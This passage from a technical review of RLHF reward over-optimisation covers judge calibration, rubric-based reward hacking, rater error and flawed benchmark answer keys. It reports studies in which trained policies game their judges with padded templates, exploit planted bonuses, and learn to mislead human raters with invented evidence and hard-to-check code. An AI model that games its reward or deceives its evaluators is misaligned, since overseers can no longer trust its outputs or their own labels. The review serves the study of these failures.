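$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the spread in quality, *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If *p* is 1% and *K* is large, the gain is at most 3.3σ with 10,000 comparisons and 4.5σ with a million. Collecting 100 times as many comparisons therefore raises the maximum gain by 37%.

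Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth using 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model's scores standing in for the true reward. The square root of the logarithm of *M* explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak, although the plain logarithm fitted almost as well. They found each peak by checking the true reward, which a developer with an unverifiable task can do only by collecting labels during training.

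### A loop of training, checking and updating

Ye and Benton designed a training procedure around such labels. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the human expert on short stories written by Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so on alignment experiment plans written by Claude Haiku 4.5. The judge that supplied the rewards was based on the same model as the policy, so it was much weaker than the expert.

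Training each policy directly on the expert's grades, to find out how much improvement was possible, raised the average score by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. The performance gap recovered is the share of that gain a cheaper method achieves. The weak judge, using the expert's grading instructions, recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for plans before the expert's scores began to fall.

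The first version of the procedure improved the judge by changing its prompt:

1. The policy writes new outputs, and the expert grades them with detailed written comments.
2. A strong model turns the comments on ten outputs into a rubric for the judge. It writes 20 candidate rubrics for stories or 10 for plans. The researchers keep the three that agree best with the expert on 800 graded stories or 960 graded plans, and average the scores they produce.
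3. The policy trains against the judge for 50 steps.
4. The expert grades about 100 new outputs. If the average score has not fallen by more than one standard deviation since the last check, training continues. Otherwise it stops, and the procedure returns to the first step.

Ye and Benton checked this often because they found over-optimisation hard to reverse once it had happened.

The second version fine-tuned the judge to reproduce the expert's full written assessments. It updated the judge at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps, each time using the expert's assessments of the current policy's outputs.

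| Method | Stories: gap recovered | Stories: expert grades saved | Plans: gap recovered | Plans: expert grades saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with the expert's instructions | 8% | – | 39% | – |
| Prompting with rubrics | up to 35% | about 50-fold | about 35% | about 30-fold |
| Fine-tuning, fewer grades | about 80% | up to 20-fold | 100% | 10-fold |
| Fine-tuning, most grades | 100% | 3-fold | 100% | – |

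Prompting used few labels but stopped helping early. In both tasks, most of the improvement came before the second rubric update, and for plans the rubrics did no better than the original instructions. Giving the judge examples of the expert's grading instead of a rubric generally led to faster over-optimisation. A version with separate examples for each story prompt was an exception, and it also recovered about 35% of the gap, using around 5,000 grades.

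Most of the expert grades in the prompting experiments were used to monitor the policy and choose between judges. Each rubric was based on comments about only ten outputs, while comparing candidate judges took hundreds of grades and each check on the policy took another hundred. A developer who plans only for the labels needed to improve the judge will therefore run out early.

Fine-tuning worked much better but needed thousands of grades before training began. When the first batch of grades was small, the story judge agreed with the expert less after fine-tuning than before. The version that used the fewest grades took 3,000 at the start and 1,500 at each update. Even with a tenfold reduction in grades, a human expert who needed half an hour per plan would spend about two and a half working years grading.

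The expert's written comments mattered more than the scores. Ye and Benton trained one story judge to predict only the expert's scores, using as much data as in their largest fine-tuning run. The policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps of every update. Another judge, trained on the comments alone, did as well as one trained on both. If human experts' comments are equally useful, it is worth paying experts to explain their grades.

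Ye and Benton trained a new policy from the beginning against each of the story judges from three successive rounds. All three judges agreed about equally well with the expert on outputs close to the untrained policy's. Training against the first judge, which had learned only from the untrained policy's stories, did not recover the full gap, but training against the second or third did. A check on the untrained policy's stories could not have predicted this difference. The later judges had also seen more grades in total, so the newer stories may not account for all of it.

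### Choosing which outputs the expert grades

Ye and Benton tried to get more from each grade by selecting outputs in two ways. One method picked the outputs on which the judge's repeated scores varied most, and the other picked those on which the judge and the expert disagreed most. Neither made the prompted judge agree better with the expert than random selection did. Agreement differed more between two prompts written from the same outputs than between the averages for the selection methods.

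This seems to conflict with the trivia experiment, where the choice of answers made an enormous difference, but Ye and Benton chose from about 100 of the policy's own outputs. A flaw that occurs once in 1,000 outputs would usually be missing from such a pool. They also measured average agreement, which one rare flaw barely affects. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead looked for outputs that the policy would write after training. Their method, envelope sampling, starts with a policy optimised against the uncorrected judge. It samples that policy's outputs, giving extra weight to those that are individually unlikely, and sends them for labelling.

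The researchers tested this on notes summarising doctor-patient conversations. The judge rewarded complete notes, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. The researchers had a language model revise the judge's rubric after seeing eight labelled notes. When the eight notes came from the untrained policy, training increased the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%. When they came from envelope sampling, the share fell to 1.0%. A language model again stood in for the expert. The method also requires a trial version of the optimised policy before the real training run.

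### How well agreement before training predicts the result

Ye and Benton measured agreement with a correlation suited to reinforcement learning. For each prompt, they subtracted the average score from the score of each output, then correlated the judge's differences with the expert's. This removes any general strictness and asks whether both graders favour the same answers to the same prompt. In a simplified model of one small training step, the change in the expert's score is

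$$\Delta J \approx \eta\;\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{expert}}\,A_{\text{judge}}\right]$$

where η is the step size and *A* is the judge's score minus its average for that prompt. A positive correlation should therefore mean that training helps, at least for one step.

The correlation between the judge's scores and the expert's was useful for choosing between similar judges, since rubrics that agreed better with the expert at the start usually led to better policies. It was less useful for comparing different methods, because judges given grading examples could correlate well with the expert and still be easy to exploit. The correlation also fell during training, and in later rounds the expert's scores sometimes dropped while it was still positive.

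A related estimate based on the training gradients was too optimistic. It predicted improvement in the great majority of cases, even when the expert's scores were falling. Ye and Benton suggest that gains and losses are asymmetric because incoherent or overly long outputs can make scores collapse suddenly. Measuring the correlation precisely took about 1,000 expert grades, far more than many calibration sets contain.

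### What the simulated expert leaves untested

In the experiments, a higher grade from the expert counts as better work. If a policy learned to get higher grades from Opus without writing better stories, the performance gap recovered would still rise. A human expert brings the same risk, because policies can learn to persuade people too. Human experts may also tire, change their standards or write less informative comments than a language model.

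The study covers two tasks, with one or two runs per method, and results varied considerably between runs with identical settings. It provides good evidence that a weaker judge can learn a stronger grader's preferences from a limited number of assessments. We still don't know how many assessments a human expert would have to write.

### Judge errors and gaps in the rubric

Rubrics seem to make a judge harder to exploit, because it has to check specific criteria instead of giving an overall impression. Several studies in 2026 tested this by training policies on rubric scores. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguished two ways this training can fail. The judge may wrongly decide that an answer meets a criterion, or it may correctly apply a rubric that omits something important.

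The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was trained on medical and scientific questions. In separate runs, its judge was either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. To find judge errors, a panel of three stronger models applied the same rubrics to the same answers. To find gaps in the rubric, strong models also compared answers without seeing it.

On the untrained policy's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria and wrongly passed 10%. Every 25 steps during training, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly passed by the judge that all three panel members rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% for medicine and from 63% to 75% for science. Newly passed criteria are more doubtful than criteria overall, so even the first figures are naturally high. The rise during training is stronger evidence of exploitation than those starting figures.

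With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% for medicine and between 19% and 28% for science, with no upward trend. This stronger judge had agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria before training. On HealthBench, a separate test, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end of training.

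Both judges made the same kinds of error in similar proportions. They passed answers that met only part of a criterion, treated an implied point as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. A rubric author can make the first error less likely by splitting a criterion that requires two things into two criteria.

The stronger judge did not fix the gaps in the rubric. In the medical run, the panel models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's answer on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but reduced factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

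The reason may be that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% depended on correctness or on leaving something out. The policy learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether changing the balance of the criteria would fix the problem, so the cause is uncertain. The verdicts without a rubric also came from language models, and physicians might care less about length.

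Some of the labels in a calibration set therefore need to come from people who compare whole answers without the rubric.

### Dropping criteria during training

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) followed the divergence over a longer run. They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. On hard medical questions, Claude's score for the largest policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. GPT-4o-mini's score for the same policy kept rising to 72%, and the gap between the two judges grew from 29 points to as much as 44. On science questions, Claude's score had fallen about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

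A judge that is always too lenient by the same amount cannot produce this pattern, because the two scores would rise and fall together. Claude's errors might have changed as the policy changed, but the answers also suggested exploitation, since many late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

To fix this, the researchers left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, using the same remaining criteria for all answers to a prompt. A template that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time. Dropping half the criteria raised Claude's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical questions, and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science questions. Dropping groups of similar criteria together helped further, since a near-duplicate could otherwise keep rewarding the same shortcut. Dropping 60% was slightly worse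 than dropping none, and giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated the answers was worse still.

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. On science questions, the policy trained with half the criteria still fell 16.4 points from its peak. Stopping ordinary training at its best checkpoint would have helped more than dropout did. It would have scored 31.2% and 67.5% on the two tests, well above the later averages with dropout on science and slightly above them on medicine. Those peaks are somewhat inflated because they are the best of many noisy measurements, but the difference on science is about ten points.

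### When exploitation begins

A developer cannot rely on one check partway through a run, because different faults appear at very different times. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known faults in a judge to measure when they appear. They added a bonus whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, praise for itself or a certain format. They tested four kinds of feature on two datasets, one feature per run.

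The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. Exploitation began around steps 68, 91 and 116 in three of them, and around steps 301, 460 and 478 in the other three. A single check at step 200 would have missed the last three. In the remaining two runs the policy never exploited the bonus, probably because it so rarely wrote a blessing when following instructions, or used the special format when answering health questions.

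The timing depended partly on how common the feature was in good answers early in training. If it was common, training reinforced it along with the quality, and the policy found the bonus sooner. Such faults are also easy to miss in a calibration set, because the outputs that contain them often deserve high scores.

Training with the unaltered judge raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1, below the untrained model's score. Wang and colleagues planted only one strong fault at a time, while a real judge may have many weaker ones, so the exact timings are unlikely to apply to real judges.

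### Judges lose accuracy on newer models

A judge can become outdated even when no policy is training against it. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned judges to pick which of two answers to a difficult mathematics problem was correct. They trained the judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Across three base models and three training methods, accuracy was 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points lower on the newer answers.

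Part of that drop may be because stronger models make subtler mistakes. To isolate the effect of outdated training data, the researchers trained other judges on the newer models' answers and tested both sets of judges on the same new answers. The judges trained on newer answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate. They were also nearly as good on the older answers, and sometimes better.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Every problem had a known answer, so the drop could be measured. On unverifiable tasks, a developer would need new labels to see it. The drop occurred even though none of the newer models had been trained against these judges. A policy trained against a judge is likely to move further towards the outputs that the judge gets wrong.

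Most of the judges were also less accurate on questions that were not in their training data, by as much as 10.2 points, even when the answers came from the same group of models. Testing a judge on new answers to questions from its training data therefore overstates its accuracy. The calibration set needs questions that nobody used to train or tune the judge.

### What a calibration set must do during training

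Human labels collected during training should include a random sample of the current policy's outputs, so that prediction-powered inference can correct the judge's scores. A random sample is a poor way to find new faults while they are still rare, so the developer can also have people label some extra outputs that the judge rates highly, and use those labels to repair the judge. These extra labels should be left out of the estimate of average quality, because highly rated outputs are not typical. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a similar approach for a policy that proposes ways to improve language models. A reward model predicts how well each proposal will work. Between stretches of training, the system carries out some of the most highly rated proposals and adds the results to the records that later predictions are based on.

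The developer also needs to set a stopping rule in advance. The rule should depend on the human score, because the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores can widen while the outputs are still improving. Ye and Benton's rule compares each check only with the previous one, so quality could fall by slightly less than the threshold at every check without triggering a stop. Comparing with the best earlier check avoids this, and saving the policy at each check lets the developer return to the best version.

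Small checks will sometimes mislead. If the share of good outputs falls from 60% to 55% between two checks of 100 labels each, the second check still has about a one in four chance of looking at least as good as the first. Reusing the same prompts with new outputs usually reduces the noise. Checking 100 outputs every 50 steps would take 2,000 labels over a 1,000-step run, or 1,000 hours of work at half an hour per label.

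For rubric-based training, Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no human labels and could help people decide when to check the policy's answers. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrank while the policy was improving. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of when the stronger panel's score peaked. But the signal depends on the rubric, so it is unlikely to reveal what the rubric leaves out.

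Once the developer has used labels to revise the judge, they can no longer use those labels to test it fairly. Ye and Benton added the outputs from each check to the pool used for later updates, which is reasonable as long as the next check uses new outputs. But in their story experiments, the prompts for choosing between judges came from the same set as the prompts for evaluating the policies, which may have made the results look slightly better.

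Choosing when to stop training also uses up labels. Suppose a developer checks 20 versions of a policy with 100 labels each, and the true share of good outputs is 60% for every version. The highest of the 20 measured shares will be about 69% on average, purely by chance. To find out how good the chosen version is, the developer needs new labels on prompts that were not used to train the policy, tune the judge or decide when to stop.

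## How often human labels are wrong

Every correction described so far treats the human label as the truth. Researchers can measure how often labels are wrong only on tasks where something other than the rater's opinion determines the correct answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two such tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first, 35 freelancers saw a long passage, a question, two possible answers and a model's argument for one of them, then said which answer was right. Three to five readers without a time limit had already determined the correct answer. In the second, ten students with Python experience judged whether a program solved a problem, and an average of 34 tests per problem determined whether it did.

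Even before any reinforcement learning, the freelancers were wrong on 41% to 43% of the questions and the students were wrong on 31% of the programs. Random guessing would have been wrong half the time. Lack of time probably explains much of the freelancers' error. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly 15 minutes to read, but the freelancers had only three minutes.

### Random and systematic error

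If a tired rater misreads a sentence, the next rater will probably read it correctly. Errors like this are random, and collecting several ratings reduces them. More ratings don't remove systematic errors, which raters make in the same direction because they share a false belief or can't see some part of what happened.

Suppose each rater is right 80% of the time and the raters' mistakes are independent. A majority of three is then right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). Suppose instead that a fifth of the outputs contain a persuasive mistake, so that each rater judges only 20% of those outputs correctly, but 95% of the rest. Each rater is still right 80% of the time overall.

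| Raters voting | Accuracy if all errors are independent | Accuracy if a fifth of outputs mislead most raters |
|---|---|---|
| One | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Three | 89.6% | 81.5% |
| Nine | 98.0% | 80.4% |

In the last column, nine raters label almost every ordinary output correctly but only 2% of the misleading ones. The gain on ordinary outputs and the loss on misleading ones nearly cancel.

Higher agreement between raters does not mean better labels here. Two raters agree on 68% of outputs if their errors are independent, and on 86% if a fifth of the outputs are misleading. A developer who looked only at agreement would trust the labels more in the second case, although extra raters would improve the labels only in the first.

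Asking the same person twice gives a rough measure of random error. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, then repeated the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). They were consistent in 73.9% of cases where they had first called one answer much better, and in 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Nobody else could have corrected these labels, because each person was asked which answer they would rather receive.

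A person with a stable preference who reports it correctly 80% of the time would repeat their choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The 80% in the table is therefore realistic for one rater. But with 75 comparisons, the margin of error is at least 11 percentage points, and some people may have changed their minds.

### Agreement in preference data

For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. More recent figures are only a little higher. *TaP* (2025), a paper on generating preference data, reports that people labelling pairs of answers to 300 prompts agreed nearly 80% of the time, compared with 60% to 75% in other work. The experts in GDPval and HealthBench agreed at similar rates.

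These figures put a lower limit on error. If one of two answers is better, two raters who disagree cannot both be right, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. At 73% agreement, the average error rate is at least 13.5%. Agreement sets no useful upper limit on error, because raters can agree on the wrong answer.

Agreement also depends heavily on the question. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a chatbot should apply a user's stated preferences, two annotators judged 400 situations. They agreed 99.25% of the time on whether the preference applied, but picked exactly the same set of acceptable replies only 62.0% of the time. Part of the drop occurs because disagreement on a single reply makes the whole set count as a mismatch. If each situation had four replies, 89% agreement on each reply would produce a figure near 62%.

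Published preference sets can understate how much annotators disagreed. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students compared outputs under explicit written criteria. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.701. The researchers removed 15% of the samples because the annotators could not reach a consensus.

### The ceiling that noise sets

Random error in the labels limits how good even a perfect scorer can look. Suppose two raters score the same outputs, and each rating is the true quality *T* plus an error:

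$$X_1 = T + E_1, \qquad X_2 = T + E_2$$

Assume that the errors are equally large for both raters and unrelated to each other and to the true quality. The correlation between the raters is then

$$c = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

and the correlation between the true quality and one rater is √*c*. If two raters correlate at 0.72, a scorer that reported the true quality exactly would correlate with either of them at about 0.85. A judge that reaches 0.80 is therefore better than it looks. If its errors are unrelated to the raters', its correlation with the truth is 0.80/0.85, or about 0.94.

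Averaging *k* raters raises the ceiling to

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,c}{1+(k-1)\,c}}$$

which is 0.94 for three raters and 0.98 for nine.

A similar ceiling applies to choices between two answers. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of people's strong preferences, and people repeated 73.9% of them. The ceiling for a model is higher than this repeat rate, because both of a person's choices contain random error, while a perfect model would add none. If the errors are independent, someone who repeats 73.9% of choices reports their underlying preference about 85% of the time, so a perfect model would match about 85% of the labels.

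This reasoning fails when raters share errors, as they did in Wen and colleagues' programming task. Two raters' verdicts correlated at 0.63, so if their errors had been independent, a rater's verdicts should have correlated with the truth at about 0.79. The actual correlation was 0.49. A crude scorer that passed any program that cleared the two easiest tests correlated with the raters at 0.59. A developer who chose between that scorer and a perfectly accurate one by their agreement with raters would have chosen the crude one.

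This may be because the raters used only a few simple tests. In a pilot, they wrote an average of 2.4 per program, so they probably missed many of the bugs that the two easiest tests missed.

### When raters misjudge what happened

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, trace many labelling errors to false beliefs about what an AI system did. They cite a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but it seemed to be holding the ball, and the evaluators rewarded it. More evaluators watching the same video would probably have made the same mistake.

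Lang and Forré assume that a person values certain features of behaviour and adds up their values. If *R* is the value of a feature, λ is how far the behaviour has it and ε is how far the rater believes it does, the error in the label is

$$\text{label}-\text{true value} = \sum_{\text{features}} (\varepsilon-\lambda)\,R$$

If grasping the ball is worth 1 and the rater believes the hand has grasped it (ε = 1) when it has not (λ = 0), the label is too high by 1. The rater is mistaken only about what happened, so a developer who knew the rater's belief could still learn from the label that grasping is good. Lang and Forré worked out when this kind of inference is mathematically possible, but they did not test it on real raters, whose beliefs are hard to establish.

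An answer's style can also mislead people about its quality. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long.

### Training on approval

To see whether training makes this worse, Wen and colleagues trained the models with reinforcement learning and had people judge the new outputs. For the passages, they used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, as a stand-in for the students' approval.

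| Measure | Passages, task-specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Rater error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed after training. With the task-specific reward, the freelancers did worse than chance. A drop in effort does not explain the result, because the freelancers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained model invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers. It also wrote programs that were harder to read, which pushed students to rely on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them.

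Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the training setup. The code cut the passages to about a tenth of their average length. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from what remained. The reward models' input did not include the passage. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could not score answers for correctness but could still reward persuasive arguments.

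When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model, training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but without the passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They repeated only one of the three experiments and did not rerun the human study. The programming setup also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if such faults explained most of the effect in programming.

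*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate supervisors who have no time to check sources, and argued that many companies lack the computing power to train on long inputs. They stand by their conclusion. The experiment remains good evidence that people under time pressure approve many wrong outputs and that a policy can learn to make its wrong outputs more convincing, but it is weak evidence that a well-built training run would have this effect.

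For calibration, how much the raters' error rate changes during training matters as much as how high it is. If a developer can measure raters' error rates on problems with known answers, the sensitivity-specificity formula for correcting a judge can also correct the raters' overall approval rate, but the error rates must be current. Suppose half of a trained policy's programs are correct, and raters approve 90% of the correct programs and 47.9% of the wrong ones. They approve 69% overall, and a larger calibration set would only estimate that 69% more precisely. Correcting it with the 29.6% false-pass rate from before training gives 65%, while using the current 47.9% rate gives the true 50%.

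### Wrong answers in expert-written benchmarks

Specialists with more time also make mistakes. The clearest evidence comes from benchmarks, where experts write a question and its answer, other experts review them, and the result becomes the ground truth for testing models.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, collected 2,500 very difficult questions from academics and other specialists. Reviewers checked the questions in two stages, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading*, they spent only a few minutes on each one and did not have to verify the answer fully. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, made the 29% estimate. Scale AI, one of the exam's two organisers, later did its own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found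 that experts disputed about 18%.

The way the organisers selected questions probably increased the share of errors. They rejected any question that leading models answered correctly, but a correct answer is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. Suppose 5 of every 100 submitted questions have wrong keys, and the models solve 80% of the other 95 but never match a wrong key. The filter keeps 19 sound questions and all 5 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to 21%. The error rate of a calibration set can rise in the same way if a developer keeps only the outputs on which people and the judge disagree.

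*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the whole exam. Outside specialists checked each question and answer, several models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the decision. They accepted 668 questions as written, revised 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. Some revisions fixed only wording or notation, so the share of wrong answers is lower than the share of questions revised or left unresolved.

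Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose original wording or answer was wrong. The gains are evidence that the revisions were right, but the reviewers had used the models' attempts to help find the errors, so some of the gain may come from reviewers accepting a model's answer too readily.

The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath had stricter checks from the start. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, and second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20 (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024, *FrontierMath*). In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set.

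The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the benchmark had grown since 2024 and the later review may have counted smaller errors. But the gap is so large that the second reviewers probably missed most of the errors. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and a reviewer who follows the author's solution can easily accept a mistake in it.

### Why harder work gets worse labels

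Errors are harder to find in longer outputs. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 specialists to referee 39 AI-written solutions to ten research problems in mathematics, with two or three referees for each solution. The referees often found that the AI systems had written out the routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest steps. Spot checks work badly on such proofs. If one page of a twelve-page proof contains the fatal gap, a rater who carefully checks three random pages has a 25% chance of reading that page.

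A labeller without the right background will miss some errors. Several of the AI-written proofs cited papers that did not contain the claimed results, and a referee who did not know those papers would have had to look them up to notice. Other steps relied on unexplained "standard arguments". A specialist can tell whether such an argument applies, but a general mathematician may have to take it on trust.

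Majority votes can also miss errors in work that spans several fields. The mathematicians who contributed a problem on random processes said that solving it had required both people who had the idea for the proof and others who knew how to establish the estimates it needed. Checking such a proof may take a similar mix. If three experts each know one of the three fields involved, only one of them can spot an error in a given field, and a majority vote will overrule that expert. One well-supported objection should therefore count for more than two approvals from people who could not have seen the problem.

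### What time, pay, specialists and discussion can fix

More time helps when raters could not otherwise read the material, but it does not guarantee a correct verdict, as FrontierMath's reviewers show. The First Proof referees met for two days, whereas reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. Two days with 30 specialists is still far more scrutiny than most calibration labels receive.

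The effect of better pay is less certain. Wen and colleagues paid freelancers $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, and paid students up to $9 for a confident correct verdict but $1 for a confident wrong one. The raters still made many mistakes, but the experiment had no flat-fee group, so it cannot show how many more they would have made without the bonus.

Specialists can catch errors that others miss, but they still need a shared standard. Some First Proof referees were unsure whether a gap called for minor or major revisions, and that distinction decided whether a proof passed. Abouzaid and colleagues told them to choose "minor" only if they were confident enough in a competent mathematician's ability to repair the gap that they would not need to see the repair. A rule like this makes verdicts more consistent, though Scientific American reported that some proofs remained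 borderline.

Discussion and written explanations help people find their own mistakes. For *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), mathematicians had to submit a full solution with each question, and in several cases writing it out exposed a mistake in the original. All contributors could then read one another's questions and solutions, and their discussions led them to fix further errors, some of them major. Discussion works less well when the participants lack the knowledge to settle the question. Zhai and colleagues listed causes for the 689 unresolved questions in Humanity's Last Exam, such as unstated assumptions, missing expertise and continuing disagreement between experts.

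Comparing the answer key with several models' answers is an easy way to find mistakes, but it can miss errors that people and models share. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) rechecked exam questions where at most one model's answer matched the key, and found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school statistics exam. This check would have missed a wrong key if two or more models had given the same wrong answer.

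## What agreement with people shows when the right answer is unknown

Wen and colleagues could count their raters' mistakes because tests and careful readers had already established the right answers. On an unverifiable task, nobody has these answers, so a calibration set contains the label a person gave each output (*h*) and the judge's grade (*j*), but not the truth about the output (*t*).

### Truth, label and score

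Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 research plans, of which 500 are sound. Reviewers accept 90% of the sound plans and 30% of the unsound ones, which is 450 and 150 respectively, or 600 in total. A judge that copies the reviewers perfectly accepts the same 600 plans, so its agreement rate is 100%, but a quarter of the plans it accepts are unsound. Prediction-powered inference based on the reviewers' labels would estimate that 60% of the plans are sound, when the true figure is 50%. More labels would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

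A judge that was always right would agree with the reviewers only on the 450 sound plans they accepted and the 350 unsound plans they rejected, or 80% of the total. So a developer who chose between the two judges by agreement would choose the copy.

The chance that a plan is sound, given the judge's grade, is

$$P(t \mid j) = \sum_h P(t \mid h, j)\,P(h \mid j)$$

The calibration set estimates the second factor, which is how the label depends on the grade. It has no data on the first, which is how the truth depends on the label. Very different situations can therefore produce the same calibration data:

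| Sound plans in 1,000 | Sound plans accepted | Unsound plans accepted | Unsound share of accepted plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| 600 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 | 60% | 60% | 80% |

In every row, reviewers accept 600 of the 1,000 plans, and the judge agrees with them on every plan. The reviewers make no mistakes in the second row and can't tell sound plans from unsound ones in the third.

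Adding reviewers can sometimes distinguish these cases. If reviewers make mistakes independently, in the first row two reviewers both accept a plan 45% of the time and three all accept it 37.8% of the time. In the second row both figures are 60%, and in the third they are 36% and 21.6%. A statistician could estimate the reviewers' error rates from such figures without knowing which plans are sound. But if all the reviewers share a false belief that makes them accept the same 150 unsound plans and reject the same 50 sound ones, both figures are 60% in the first row too, just as they would be if the reviewers made no mistakes.

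Training a policy to earn acceptance can make matters worse. Suppose 100 of the 500 unsound plans are persuasive, and reviewers accept 98% of those but only 13% of the other 400. Reviewers still accept 30% of unsound plans overall. Suppose also that the judge exactly predicts the share of reviewers who would accept each kind of plan, and that training favours high-scoring plans as in the earlier exponential model. The table shows the result as training strength, *k*, increases.

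| Strength of training, *k* | Plans people accept | Plans that are sound | Unsound share of accepted plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 91% | 76% | 25% |
| 20 | 94% | 50% | 52% |
| 40 | 97% | 17% | 84% |

Training helps at first because it removes plans that reviewers can see are bad. After that, the main way to raise the score is to replace sound plans with persuasive unsound ones. This is over-optimisation against the reviewers themselves. The judge predicts their ratings perfectly in every row, so fresh human labels would show quality rising throughout training.

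### When the label is the answer

This problem does not arise when the developer wants to predict people's verdicts themselves. If a chatbot writes two birthday poems and the user prefers the second, that preference is the correct answer to predict. People still give inconsistent answers, but averaging over more choices reduces the effect.

The developer still has to decide whose judgment counts and when to collect it. A book's buyers may disagree with its critics, and a user may enjoy flattering advice today and regret it next month. Many tasks also mix matters of taste with matters of fact. Readers' opinions settle whether an essay about the French Revolution is enjoyable, but not whether its dates are right.

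A research plan can fail however much experts like it, so research taste is mostly not a matter of taste in this sense. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. They wrote that human judgement has to serve as the ground truth for the tasks that are hardest to verify. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

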